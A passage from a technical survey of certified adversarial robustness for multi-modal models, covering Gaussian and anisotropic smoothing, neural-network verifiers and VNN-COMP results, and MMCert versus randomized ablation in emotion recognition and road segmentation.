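Chaining loses nothing for l1 budgets under uniform noise. Eiras and colleagues also derived a joint certificate for this case, using uniform noise between −λ and λ. The ratios r_i/λ_i add up in the joint certificate, as they do in chaining, and their sum must stay below the gap between the top two vote shares. With two classes, p_A = 0.99 and λ = 1, the limit is 0.98 for one input and 0.49 each for two inputs with equal budgets, and chaining gives the same 0.49. This matches the geometry, because the smallest l1 ball around a product of l1 balls has a radius equal to the sum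 of the budgets.

In the l-infinity exception, the product set is exactly an l-infinity ball, but adding a second input still lowers the certified budget because the attacker has more values to change. Gaussian noise can certify l-infinity budgets, but the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of input values, as Hong and colleagues list in their comparison of noise types. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the certificate allows each value to change by up to about 0.76 of one brightness step out of 255. Adding a depth image of the same width and height brings the total to 200,704 values and lowers the limit to 0.66 of a step.

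### One noise level for inputs of different scale

Joining the inputs is wasteful when the defender adds the same noise to all of them. Suppose a model takes a colour image with brightness between 0 and 1 and a depth image in metres, with l2 budgets of 0.2 and 2. With p_A = 0.99, a single noise level must satisfy √(0.2² + 2²)/σ < 2.33, so σ must be at least about 0.86. Noise of 0.86 metres may do little harm to a depth image of a street, but noise of 0.86 in brightness would hide almost everything in the colour image.

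Using a separate noise level for each input avoids this. With 0.125 for the colour image and 1.25 for the depth image, each ratio is 1.6, and the squares add up to 5.12, below the limit of 5.41. The colour image now needs about a seventh of the noise, and the depth image needs about one and a half times as much. The defender can lower the colour noise further, to 0.1, by raising the depth noise to 1.7. But the colour noise cannot go below 0.2/2.33 = 0.086, however much noise the depth image receives, because at that point an attack on the colour image alone could force a tie.

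All these figures use a fixed vote share of 0.99. In practice, the vote share changes with the noise, and the best pair depends on how well the base model performs with noise in each input. A defender can measure this on validation data before deployment.

This requires no new theory, because dividing all depths by 10 and then adding noise of 0.125 to both inputs gives the same result as using the two separate levels. Many systems already rescale their inputs, but usually by the range or spread of the data, which may have little to do with the attacker's budgets. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same root-sum-of-squares formula with separate noise for a camera and a laser scanner.

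### A noise level for every pixel

The same formula allows a different σ for each number in an input, so a defender can add less noise where the model is sensitive and more where it is not. The certified region is then an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by a different amount in each direction. *ANCER*, Eiras and colleagues' method based on this idea, chooses the noise separately for each test image. It starts from the best single σ for that image and adjusts the individual values over 100 steps to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. A constraint is meant to keep the largest ball inside the ellipsoid at least as big as the ball a single σ would certify.

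They tested the method on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They report the following certified accuracies for base models trained the way Cohen and colleagues trained theirs. The three methods are directly comparable because the radius is that of an ordinary l2 ball.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Fixed σ | One σ per image | One σ per number |
|---|---|---|---|
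| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 24% | 42% |

On ImageNet, most of the gain came from varying the noise within an image, and only a small part came from choosing a noise level for each image. All these experiments used a single modality. They suggest that equal noise can be a poor choice even among the pixels of one photograph, whose values all share the same unit.

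However, the formula assumes that the clean and attacked inputs receive the same noise, and a system that chooses noise based on the input may choose differently after an attack. *ANCER* deals with this by storing the regions it has already certified and comparing each new input with them. Each prediction then takes longer as the number of stored regions grows, and the result can depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In their experiments, Eiras and colleagues withheld a prediction whenever two certified regions overlapped. They recommend the method for offline use, where speed matters less.

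Hong and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the noise. The simplest uses a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image, where the main object usually is. Another learns one pattern for the whole dataset, and the most flexible uses a small neural network to produce a pattern for each input. Hong and colleagues report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy than earlier methods at large radii, but this is a relative gain over a low baseline.

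The proof for the most flexible version uses the noise pattern chosen for the clean input on attacked versions of that input too. A deployed system receives only the attacked version and would have to compute the pattern from that, so the proof does not cover a system that recomputes the noise for each input. The fixed pattern and the dataset-wide pattern do not have this problem, and neither does a multi-modal defender who sets one σ per modality in advance.

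The noise can also have a nonzero mean. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that the certified radius does not depend on this mean. Hong and colleagues therefore shift the noisy copies towards values that the base model labels more reliably, which raises the vote share.

Both *ANCER* and Hong and colleagues' method also report the ellipsoid's volume as an equivalent radius, but this radius is a poor guide to whether the certificate covers a particular pair of budgets. Suppose two inputs of equal length have noise levels of 0.1 and 1.6, with p_A = 0.99. The volume corresponds to a radius of 0.93, but the certificate does not cover budgets of 0.25 and 0.25, because 0.25/0.1 is 2.5, which exceeds the limit of 2.33. The largest ball inside the ellipsoid has a radius of only 0.23, yet the certificate does cover budgets of 0.15 and 2. For a multi-modal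 model, the useful test is to put the actual budgets into the formula.

### Verifiers that take the product set directly

Smoothing starts from a ball because it measures an attack by one distance. Bound-propagation verifiers, which follow possible changes through a network layer by layer, start from a range for each input number. These ranges can have any widths and units, so a box-shaped product set needs no conversion.

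For example, a tiny network might take two inputs, a brightness x between 0.4 and 0.6 and a distance y between 1 and 3 metres. It computes h = max(0, 2x − y + 1) and outputs z = h + y. The prediction changes if z reaches 3.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. The quantity 2x − y + 1 lies between −1.2 and 1.2, so h lies between 0 and 1.2, and z lies between 1 and 4.2, which does not rule out 3.5. The bound is too high because h reaches 1.2 only when y is 1, and the interval for h does not record that.

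Linear relaxation keeps it by bounding h with a linear function of the inputs. Over this range, h is at most 0.5 × (2x − y + 1) + 0.6. Adding y gives z ≤ x + 0.5y + 1.1, which is at most 3.2, so the prediction is safe.

If the threshold were 3.1, this bound would be too weak, and a verifier could split the problem in two. When 2x − y + 1 is negative, h is 0 and z equals y, which is at most 3. Otherwise z equals 2x + 1, which is at most 2.2. The output therefore never exceeds 3. This method is called branch and bound. It can eventually settle many problems exactly, but the number of cases may grow very quickly with the size of the network.

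Linear relaxation also works when the budget of each modality is an l2 distance. Suppose a verifier has bounded the output by a linear function with weights w_1 on the first input and w_2 on the second. The most that this function can change over the product set is

r_1 ‖w_1‖₂ + r_2 ‖w_2‖₂

For a verifier, the enclosing ball would be a poor substitute for the product of balls. If the output depends only on the first input and the budgets are equal, the ball gives a bound that is 41% too high. A verifier has access to the weights, so it can detect that changes to the second input have no effect. Smoothing treats the model as a black box, so its certificate must also hold for a model that depends on both inputs in the most damaging proportion, and the ball's extra volume makes no difference.

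### How far verifiers scale

Developers of verifiers compare their tools each year at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which its developers built in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, was a close second.

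For each problem, a tool tries to prove that a property holds for every input in the given ranges or to find a counterexample. The winning tool had these results on some of the larger or more complex networks.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Image generators with two inputs | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 21 |
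| ResNets, 100 classes of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| ResNet, 200 classes of small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |

The image generators are an example of a product set because their two inputs vary at once, each within its own range. One input is a distance, and the other is a list of four numbers that controls the surroundings. The generator produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and the task is to prove that a second network's estimate of the distance from the picture stays close to the requested value. The two inputs contain only five numbers in total, so the leading tools' success here is little evidence that they would work on a model that takes a full image and a sound recording.

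The number of parameters also predicts difficulty poorly. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and the largest allowed change was one brightness step out of 255, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 problems within the time limit. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, it gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, and this test is unlikely to expose a false proof because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known attacks.

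Certified accuracy better reflects ordinary use. Ladner and colleagues report it for convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, the best result was 66.04% when every pixel value could change by up to two brightness steps, and 35.49% for eight steps. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, the best result was 28.35% for one step. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image but still ran out of time on 5% of images across all networks, and on 14% for the worst network.

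These results are competitive with smoothing on small images. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by two steps produces an l2 change of up to 0.43. Eiras and colleagues report that ordinary smoothing with a fixed σ certifies 71% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 51% at 0.5, so its accuracy at 0.43 is between 51% and 71%. The comparison is rough because the networks and training methods differ.

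Verifiers are starting to support multi-modal problems explicitly. The competition's new problem format, VNN-LIB 2.0, was ready in 2026, and the developers of PyRAT, the third-placed tool, extended PyRAT to handle several inputs. One of the new benchmarks has "multimodal" in its name and contains 50 problems for a single network. The name matches *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a model with about 20 million parameters that uses sound and video to predict whether a speaker has finished, but Ladner and colleagues do not describe the network. Two tools solved the benchmark, both by finding counterexamples to all 50 problems. No method could have certified those inputs at the stated ranges, so the benchmark did not test whether the tools can prove a multi-modal model safe.

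The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, while LLaVA 1.6, which Seferis and colleagues certified by smoothing, has at least seven billion.

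## Video and sound: randomized ablation against MMCert in emotion recognition

An attacker may completely replace a few frames of a video and leave the rest unchanged. This change can be very large in the l2 norm, so certificates based on Gaussian noise are of little use against it. A limit on the number of changed elements is more natural, and the matching smoothing method deletes elements at random instead of adding noise.

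A defender can certify a model that takes video and sound by merging both inputs into one list and using randomized ablation, a single-input method, or by sampling from each input separately, as MMCert does. In a test on emotion recognition, MMCert certified more than 40% of clips at an attack budget where the merged method certified none. MMCert's advantage is real, but the merged method scored 0% because the test used so few votes.

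### Smoothing by deletion

Levine and Feizi (2019) developed randomized ablation for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. The defender makes many copies of an image with n pixels, keeps k randomly chosen pixels in each copy and blanks out the rest. The base model classifies each copy, and the most common class becomes the prediction, as in Gaussian smoothing.

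The base model must be able to tell a blank (deleted) pixel from a black one. For grey images, Levine and Feizi store each brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so that black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0), and use (0, 0) for a blank. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues filled deleted pixels with random values, which left the base model unable to tell real pixels from noise. On ImageNet, their method could guarantee the typical prediction against a change to only one pixel, compared with 16 for ablation.

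The proof is short. Suppose the attacker changes r pixels. A copy that happens to keep none of them is identical before and after the attack, so the base model must give it the same label. The probability of drawing such a copy is

O = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This probability can be called the overlap. The attack can affect only the remaining copies, so the winning label loses at most 1 − O of the vote. It keeps its majority if p_A − (1 − O) > 0.5, or

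p_A > 1.5 − O

For example, an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If the defender keeps 45 and the attacker changes eight, the overlap is about 0.62. The prediction is safe if the base model gives the winning label on more than 88% of copies.

Keeping more pixels makes the base model more accurate but makes each ablated copy more likely to contain a changed pixel. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST. Their median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

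| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.90% | 0 pixels |
| 25 | 93.05% | 5 pixels |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 pixels |

The most accurate setting therefore does not have the best certificates. This matters for the later comparison with MMCert, which uses settings chosen by accuracy.

### One list or two

Wang and colleagues adapted randomized ablation to several modalities by joining all their elements into one list. The defender draws k elements from this list, separates them into modalities again and passes them to the base model. If the modalities have n_1, …, n_T elements, the list has n = n_1 + … + n_T. An attacker who uses every budget in full changes r_1 + … + r_T entries, so the overlap is

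O_merged = C(n − r_1 − … − r_T, k) / C(n, k)

This gives a valid joint certificate. MMCert instead draws k_i elements from each modality i. The draws are independent, so the probability of avoiding every changed element is the product of the separate probabilities:

O_separate = [C(n_1 − r_1, k_1) / C(n_1, k_1)] × … × [C(n_T − r_T, k_T) / C(n_T, k_T)]

Suppose an input has four image frames and six sound frames, and the attacker changes one of each. Drawing two elements from the merged list of ten avoids both changes with probability C(8, 2)/C(10, 2) = 28/45 ≈ 0.622. Drawing one image frame and one sound frame avoids them with probability 3/4 × 5/6 = 0.625.

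Wang and colleagues prove MMCert's guarantee with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When the attacker replaces elements, there are three kinds of copy:

- Copies that contain an original element the attacker has replaced can occur only before the attack. Their likelihood ratio is 0.
- Copies made up entirely of untouched elements are equally likely before and after. Their ratio is 1.
- Copies that contain one of the attacker's elements can occur only afterwards. Their ratio is infinite.

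The worst base model gives the winning label to as many of the disappearing copies as it can, and gives the runner-up label to all the new ones. The winner's share falls to p_A − (1 − O), while the runner-up's rises to p_B + (1 − O). Apart from tiny rounding terms, the prediction is certified if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − O)

When the overlap is 0.61 and the top two labels have shares of 0.99 and 0.01 before the attack, the attack can at worst change those shares to 0.60 and 0.40, so the top label stays ahead.

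If the defender knows only that the runner-up has at most 1 − p_A of the vote, the condition becomes p_A ≥ 1.5 − O, which is essentially Levine and Feizi's rule. MMCert's certification rule for replaced elements is therefore as strict as ablation's. The methods differ in the overlap and in how consistently the base model votes on the copies.

### Equal keep fractions remove the difference in overlap

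When the budgets are small compared with the number of elements, each changed element is missing from a copy with probability of about one minus the keep fraction. The two overlaps are therefore approximately

O_merged ≈ (1 − k/n)^(r_1 + r_2)

O_separate ≈ (1 − k_1/n_1)^(r_1) × (1 − k_2/n_2)^(r_2)

If all the keep fractions are equal, MMCert and the merged method, which samples from a single list of both modalities, have nearly the same overlap. For a clip with 108 image frames and 79,380 sound elements, the sizes in the emotion test, keeping one element in 27 leaves four image frames and 2,940 sound elements under MMCert, and 2,944 elements in total under the merged method. If the attacker replaces eight elements in each modality, the overlap is 0.541 for MMCert and 0.547 for the merged method, so sampling each modality separately is very slightly worse.

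MMCert can gain overlap only by keeping different fractions of the two inputs. This helps when the base model needs a large share of one modality but very little of the other.

Wang and colleagues instead argue that single-input defences do poorly mainly because the set of joint attacks is not a simple l0 ball. But as with Gaussian noise, covering the extra attacks in the enclosing ball does not weaken the certificate, because the merged overlap depends only on the total number of changes.

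MMCert can safely keep a different fraction of each modality only because the attacker has a separate limit for each one. In the emotion test, it keeps 5 of the 108 image frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 sound elements. If the attacker could move the whole sound budget to the picture and replace 16 image frames, MMCert's overlap would fall to 0.44, and no certificate would be possible. The merged method's overlap would still be 0.54.

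### The emotion recognition test

The test used RAVDESS, a dataset that Livingstone and Russo (2018) made and described in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. It contains recordings of 24 professional actors speaking matched sentences in a neutral North American accent while expressing different emotions, so a model has to rely on faces and voices more than on words. Wang and colleagues used 60 clips from each actor, covering seven emotions, and kept four actors (240 clips) for testing.

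Each clip lasts 3.6 seconds and has 108 image frames and 79,380 of what the paper calls audio frames. The audio rate is therefore 22,050 frames per second, a common sampling rate for digital sound, so each "audio frame" appears to be a single reading of the sound wave, more clearly called a "sound reading".

The base model comes from *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data* (Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj, 2022). It has one branch for the face and one for the voice, and it gives most weight to features on which the two agree. Chumachenko and colleagues also studied what happens when one input is missing, and they trained some versions with modality dropout, which randomly blanks out or weakens one input.

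| Training | Both inputs | Sound only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.00% | 18.58% | 22.83% |
| With modality dropout | 81.58% | 58.08% | 72.83% |

With seven emotions, guessing would be right about 14% of the time, so the ordinary model was of little use with only one input. After dropout training, it recognised most emotions from the face alone, so a model can handle missing data, but only if it is trained to.

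Wang and colleagues likewise found that the original training gave low accuracy on randomly sampled partial inputs. They retrained the model for each method on inputs that kept between 0% and 5% of their elements. MMCert used k_1 = 5 image frames and k_2 = 1,000 sound readings. They set k = 3,000 for randomized ablation so that its accuracy without an attack would be similar to MMCert's. Both methods used N = 100 votes per clip and α = 0.001.

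MMCert did better than randomized ablation at every combination of attack budgets tested. When the attacker could replace eight elements in each modality, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the clips, compared with 0% for randomized ablation.

### What 100 votes can certify

Readers can check this comparison by calculation because the overlap depends only on the published settings. The next table shows the calculated overlap for eight replaced elements in each modality.

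| | Merged list | MMCert |
|---|---|---|
| Image frames in each copy | 4.1 on average | 5 |
| Sound readings in each copy | 2,996 on average | 1,000 |
| Chance of avoiding the changed image frames | 0.735 | 0.675 |
| Chance of avoiding the changed sound readings | 0.735 | 0.904 |
| Overlap | 0.540 | 0.610 |

MMCert is slightly more exposed to changes in the picture and much less to changes in the sound. It needs a vote share of 1.5 − 0.610 = 0.890, while the merged method needs 0.960.

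With 100 votes, even a unanimous result gives a lower bound of only 0.001^(1/100) = 0.933. This is below 0.960, so randomized ablation could not certify any clip at this budget and had to score 0%, however good its base model was.

MMCert divides α by the seven emotions, which lowers the bound for a unanimous vote to 0.915, still above the required 0.890. With 99 votes the bound is 0.892, which is just enough, but with 98 it is 0.872, so a clip needs about 99 correct votes out of 100 to be certified.

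The same calculation for smaller budgets shows the gap between the methods more clearly. It handles α as each method does and assumes that the runner-up may have all the remaining votes.

| Elements replaced in each modality | Share needed, merged | Share needed, MMCert | Votes needed, merged | Votes needed, MMCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.765 | 0.716 | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| 6 | 0.870 | 0.808 | 97 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
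| 7 | 0.916 | 0.850 | 100 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| 8 | 0.960 | 0.890 | impossible | 99 of 100 |

At four elements, the requirements for MMCert and randomized ablation differ by only two votes. At eight, MMCert needs a nearly unanimous vote, while randomized ablation, which merges the modalities, cannot succeed at all. The published example falls at the point where randomized ablation first needs more votes than are available.

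More votes would remove this obstacle. With 1,000 votes, the merged method could certify a clip at a budget of eight if about 98% of its copies had the right label, and MMCert could if about 93% did. Wang and colleagues tried between 20 and 1,000 votes for MMCert, and its certified accuracy rose with the number of votes. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 votes per certificate.

With unlimited votes and a base model that labels every copy correctly, the largest equal budgets would be nine elements per modality for the merged method and eleven for MMCert. The merged method barely reaches nine, with an overlap of 0.5003. These limits hold for any base model as long as the keep fractions stay the same.

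If about 99 votes were necessary, then in over 40% of the clips the model recognised the emotion almost every time from five random image frames and about 1% of the sound. The evidence for an emotion must therefore be spread over much of the clip, which makes the task well suited to deletion. Sampling of this kind certified nothing in a later test by Delattre and colleagues, which used memes whose meaning depends on specific words and image details together.

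### Where MMCert's real advantage comes from

The overlap explains only part of MMCert's lead. Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who could replace more image frames than sound readings, keeping k, k_1 and k_2 the same. For eight image frames and two sound readings, the calculated overlap is 0.681 for the merged method and 0.659 for MMCert, so the merged method needs a lower vote share (0.819 against 0.842). But they report that MMCert did better at all the ratios they tried, which suggests that its base model voted more consistently.

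One likely reason for MMCert's advantage is that its copies always contain five image frames, while the number varies in the merged method. By calculation, about 8% of the merged method's copies contain at most one image frame, and 1.6% contain none. Wang and colleagues give this variation as their second reason, because it makes training and prediction less stable. The effect should be greatest at large budgets, because a clip that needs 97 correct votes out of 100 can lose its certificate through mistakes on these few copies alone.

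The average number of frames also matters. To reach MMCert's overlap of 0.61 at a budget of eight, the merged method would have to reduce k to about 2,400. Its copies would then contain about 3.3 image frames and 2,400 sound readings on average. MMCert's copies contain five image frames and 1,000 sound readings at the same overlap. Giving up sound readings for more image frames probably helps, because an image frame shows a whole face while a sound reading is a single number. Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect of the average separately from the effect of steady counts. A version of MMCert with equal keep fractions would separate them, because it would have steady counts but almost the same overlap as the merged method.

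MMCert reduces but does not eliminate the loss from protecting a second modality. Under the same ideal conditions as before, it could certify 13 replaced image frames if the sound stayed fixed, and 11 if the attacker could also replace 11 sound readings. As with Gaussian noise, no certificate can avoid this loss at a given vote share and sampling scheme without more information about the base model. The merged method could certify 18 image frames alone but only nine changes in each modality, because changes to either modality count toward the same total of 18.

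Chaining would also have been a poor choice here. It subtracts the possible loss from the image changes (1 − 0.675) and then the possible loss from the sound changes (1 − 0.904), which counts twice the copies that contain both kinds of change. This raises the required vote share from 0.890 to 0.921, above MMCert's bound of 0.915 for a unanimous vote. With 100 votes, chaining would have reduced the 40% to zero with the same sampling and base model.

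### Is matching clean accuracy a fair comparison?

The comparison needs a rule for setting k, because a defender can always increase the overlap by keeping fewer elements. Matching the methods' accuracy without an attack prevents either one from gaining larger certificates by sacrificing that accuracy. But this accuracy depends only on which label gets the most votes. A clip counts as correct whether the right label gets 55 votes out of 100 or 99, although at large budgets only the clip with 99 can be certified.

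Two methods with equal clean accuracy can therefore have very different vote shares, and the k that gives them equal accuracy may not be the best k for certification. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could double the median certificate from four pixels to eight by giving up about two percentage points of accuracy. In the emotion test, k = 2,000 would have raised the merged method's overlap at a budget of eight to 0.665 and lowered the required vote share to 0.835. But each copy would have had only 2.7 image frames on average, so the method's accuracy might have dropped sharply. Comparing both methods over a range of k, with more votes, would show how much accuracy each must give up for a larger certificate.

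The choice of baseline also matters. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of L_0 Adversarial Attacks*, train an ensemble in which each member sees a different, non-overlapping set of features, so one changed feature can affect only one member's vote. They report a median certificate of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 for the best smoothing-based defence, and say their method runs up to 3,000 times faster. They tested images and tabular data, not video with sound. The method should also work on a merged list of elements, but each member would have to recognise an emotion from its own fixed part of the clip.

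### Added and deleted elements

An attacker can also lengthen or shorten a recording. MMCert covers this, but the original randomized ablation does not, because it was designed for images, which have a fixed number of pixels.

When the attacker only adds elements, all the original copies remain possible but become less likely. Let A be the probability that a copy of the attacked input contains only original elements:

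A = [C(n_1, k_1) / C(n_1 + r_1, k_1)] × … × [C(n_T, k_T) / C(n_T + r_T, k_T)]

The winner keeps at least A · p_A of the vote, and the runner-up gets at most A · p_B + (1 − A). The prediction is safe if

p_A − p_B ≥ (1 − A) / A

When the attacker only deletes elements, some copies disappear but no new ones replace them, so the required lead is 1 − O, half the lead required for replacement. Wang and colleagues compared the three attacks with ten elements in each modality. The last column below shows their results, and the other figures are calculated from their settings.

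| Attack | Vote share needed | Votes needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace ten in each | 0.963 | impossible with 100 | 0% |
| Add ten to each | 0.891 | 99 of 100 | over 40% |
| Delete ten from each | 0.732 | 89 of 100 | over 60% |

The calculation fits the measurements well. Adding ten elements requires almost the same vote share as replacing eight, and certified accuracy is over 40% in both cases. The 0% for replacing ten is again due to the limited number of votes. The overlap is 0.537, so with enough votes a very consistent model could still be certified on some inputs.

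The guarantees for added and deleted elements depend on how the system handles time. The proof treats an untouched frame as the same element after the attack, but inserting a frame at the start shifts every later frame by one position. If the base model receives each frame's time in the video, its input would change even for untouched frames, and the formula would overstate the overlap. The defender can avoid this by passing the sampled elements to the model in order but without their original positions.

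Cropping causes a similar problem. The test clips were all cut or padded to 3.6 seconds. If a deployed system trims the attacked video to 108 frames before sampling, ten frames added at the start push ten original frames off the end. The trimmed video then has ten replaced frames, so the weaker certificate for replacement applies.

### How large a budget of eight is

Equal budgets for image frames and sound readings cover very different amounts of data. Eight image frames are about 0.27 seconds of video, and the attacker may change every pixel in them. Eight sound readings last 0.36 milliseconds. Even if the video is untouched and the base model is perfect, MMCert with k_2 = 1,000 can certify at most 54 replaced sound readings, or 2.4 milliseconds. Dubbing one syllable or adding faint noise to the whole recording far exceeds the budget. So does changing every image frame slightly, because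 all 108 frames then count as changed.

This also explains why the merged method does badly. Its list contains 735 almost interchangeable sound readings for every image frame, but every item has the same chance of being kept, so the method cannot use a different keep fraction for the few image frames.

The defender can choose larger elements, because MMCert's theorem works for any division of the input. The sound could be split into 108 blocks of 735 readings, each as long as one image frame. If the defender keeps five blocks and five image frames, the calculated limit is seven of each, again with unlimited votes and a perfect base model. The certificate would then cover arbitrary changes to about 0.23 seconds of both picture and sound, but the base model would have to recognise the emotion from five image frames and 0.17 seconds of sound in short pieces. Wang and colleagues did not test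 this division. It would also give the two modalities equal keep fractions, and the merged method would have nearly the same overlap as MMCert.

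## Colour and depth images: unequal budgets in road segmentation

In the emotion test, one modality had 735 times as many elements as the other, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of unequal budgets. MMCert's second experiment isolates it better because the two inputs are images of the same size. When the attacker may change four times as many depth pixels as colour pixels, sampling each image separately loses about half as much overlap as sampling from a merged list. Separate sampling has no advantage when the budgets are equal, and it does worse than the merged list when the defender guesses wrongly about the attacker.

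### The task and the settings

Road segmentation labels every pixel of a street scene as drivable or not. The KITTI road benchmark has 289 training images and 290 test images of city streets, but it provides correct labels only for the training images (cvlibs, *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013*, 2013). Wang and colleagues therefore divided the labelled images into 231 for training and 58 for testing. Each sample pairs a colour image with a depth image, both 375 × 1,242 pixels. Each pixel counts as one element, so each modality has 465,750 elements. When the attacker changes a colour pixel, all three of its colour values may change.

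The base model comes from *SNE-RoadSeg* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It converts the depth image into surface normals, which record the direction each surface faces. A road is nearly flat, so its normals are similar. One part of the network then processes the colours, another processes the normals, and the model combines the two.

MMCert keeps k_1 = 9,000 colour pixels and k_2 = 1,000 depth pixels in each copy. The merged version of randomized ablation keeps k = 10,000 pixels from the joined list, or about 5,000 from each image. This gives it accuracy similar to MMCert's when there is no attack. Both methods use 100 votes and α = 0.001. By default, the attacker's depth budget r_2 is one to four times the colour budget r_1.

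### Certifying 465,750 labels at once

A segmentation model is in effect one classifier per pixel. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, explain why the obvious ways of certifying such a model fail. Two noisy copies of an image rarely produce the same label map, so certifying the whole map as a single answer fails. Certifying each pixel separately also fails if every pixel must pass, because one unstable pixel is enough to prevent certification. Their method abstains on unstable pixels and certifies the rest.

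Because an image has so many pixels, a 0.1% chance of error per certificate could produce about 466 false certificates. The Bonferroni correction divides this error rate, α, by the number of pixels, which limits each certificate's chance of being wrong to about two in a billion. The chance of any false certificate in the image then stays below 0.1%, but each pixel needs far more agreement among the votes to be certified.

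The Holm–Bonferroni method is less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same overall guarantee. For each pixel, the defender finds the smallest error probability α* at which the pixel's certificate would hold, then sorts the pixels from the smallest α* to the largest. The first α* must be at most α/n, the second at most α/(n − 1), and so on, where n is the number of pixels. At the first failure, the defender abstains on that pixel and all later ones.

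Suppose the attacker may change ten pixels in each image. MMCert's overlap is then 0.805, so a pixel needs a vote share of 1.5 − 0.805 = 0.695. A pixel certified on its own would need 85 votes out of 100. The Bonferroni correction raises this to 95. With Holm–Bonferroni, 94 votes are enough if at least 29% of the image's pixels have 95 or more, and 93 are enough if 88% of the pixels have at least 94.

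It cannot raise the largest budget, because the first pixel still has to meet the Bonferroni level. At that level, a unanimous vote of 100 gives a lower bound of only

(0.001 / (2 × 465,750))^(1/100) ≈ 0.813

where the 2 is for the two possible labels. The overlap must therefore be at least 0.687. Below that, no pixel in any image can be certified, and every certified score drops to zero at once.

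Fischer and colleagues saw a drop of this kind on street scenes of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, using 300 copies of each image with Gaussian noise added. Certified accuracy fell slowly as they raised the required vote share to 0.92, then collapsed. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.931 for their settings.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) still uses their procedure for segmentation. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) names the abstained pixels as a key limitation. Some abstentions are avoidable because the proof assumes the worst attack for each pixel separately, and a single attack is unlikely to be the worst for every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a later method that benefits from using the local dependencies in segmentation networks.

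### Scoring a partly certified image

Wang and colleagues report three scores, each a lower bound on quality under attack. They count a pixel whose label is both correct and certified as a true positive (TP) if the label is "road" and a true negative (TN) if it is "not road". They count all other pixels labelled "road" as false positives (FP) and all others labelled "not road" as false negatives (FN).

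- Certified pixel accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Certified F-score = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Certified IoU (intersection over union) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a model labels 40 of 100 pixels "road" and 60 "not road", and 30 of the road labels and 54 of the others are both correct and certified. Then TP = 30, FP = 10, TN = 54 and FN = 6. The certified pixel accuracy is 84%, the F-score 79% and the IoU 65%. A correct but uncertified road pixel counts as a false positive. The bounds are still valid because the formulas use FP and FN only as a sum, which is the number of pixels that could be wrong after an attack.

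Pixel accuracy can mislead when most of the image is not road. If road covers 20% of a scene, a model that labels every pixel "not road" has a certified pixel accuracy of 80% at every budget where a unanimous vote is enough to certify a pixel, while its F-score and IoU are zero. F-score and IoU can also overstate how well a model uses the image if it has learned where roads usually appear in pictures taken from a car. Running the model on blank images would show how much of the score comes from position alone, but Wang and colleagues do not report this baseline.

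### What each changed pixel costs

The overlap is a product with roughly one factor per changed pixel, so its logarithm is a sum:

−ln O ≈ c_1 r_1 + c_2 r_2, where c_i = −ln(1 − k_i/n_i)

Each changed pixel thus adds a nearly fixed amount to a total that, with 100 votes, may not exceed 0.376 (−ln 0.687). Under MMCert, a colour pixel adds 0.0195 and a depth pixel adds 0.0021. Under the merged method, a pixel of either type adds 0.0108.

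The table below gives the calculated amount by which each unit of r_1 (one colour pixel and the depth pixels that go with it) weakens the certificate, and the largest r_1 at which a unanimous pixel could be certified.

| Budgets | Cost, merged | Cost, MMCert | Largest r_1, merged | Largest r_1, MMCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_2 = r_1 | 0.0216 | 0.0217 | 17 | 17 |
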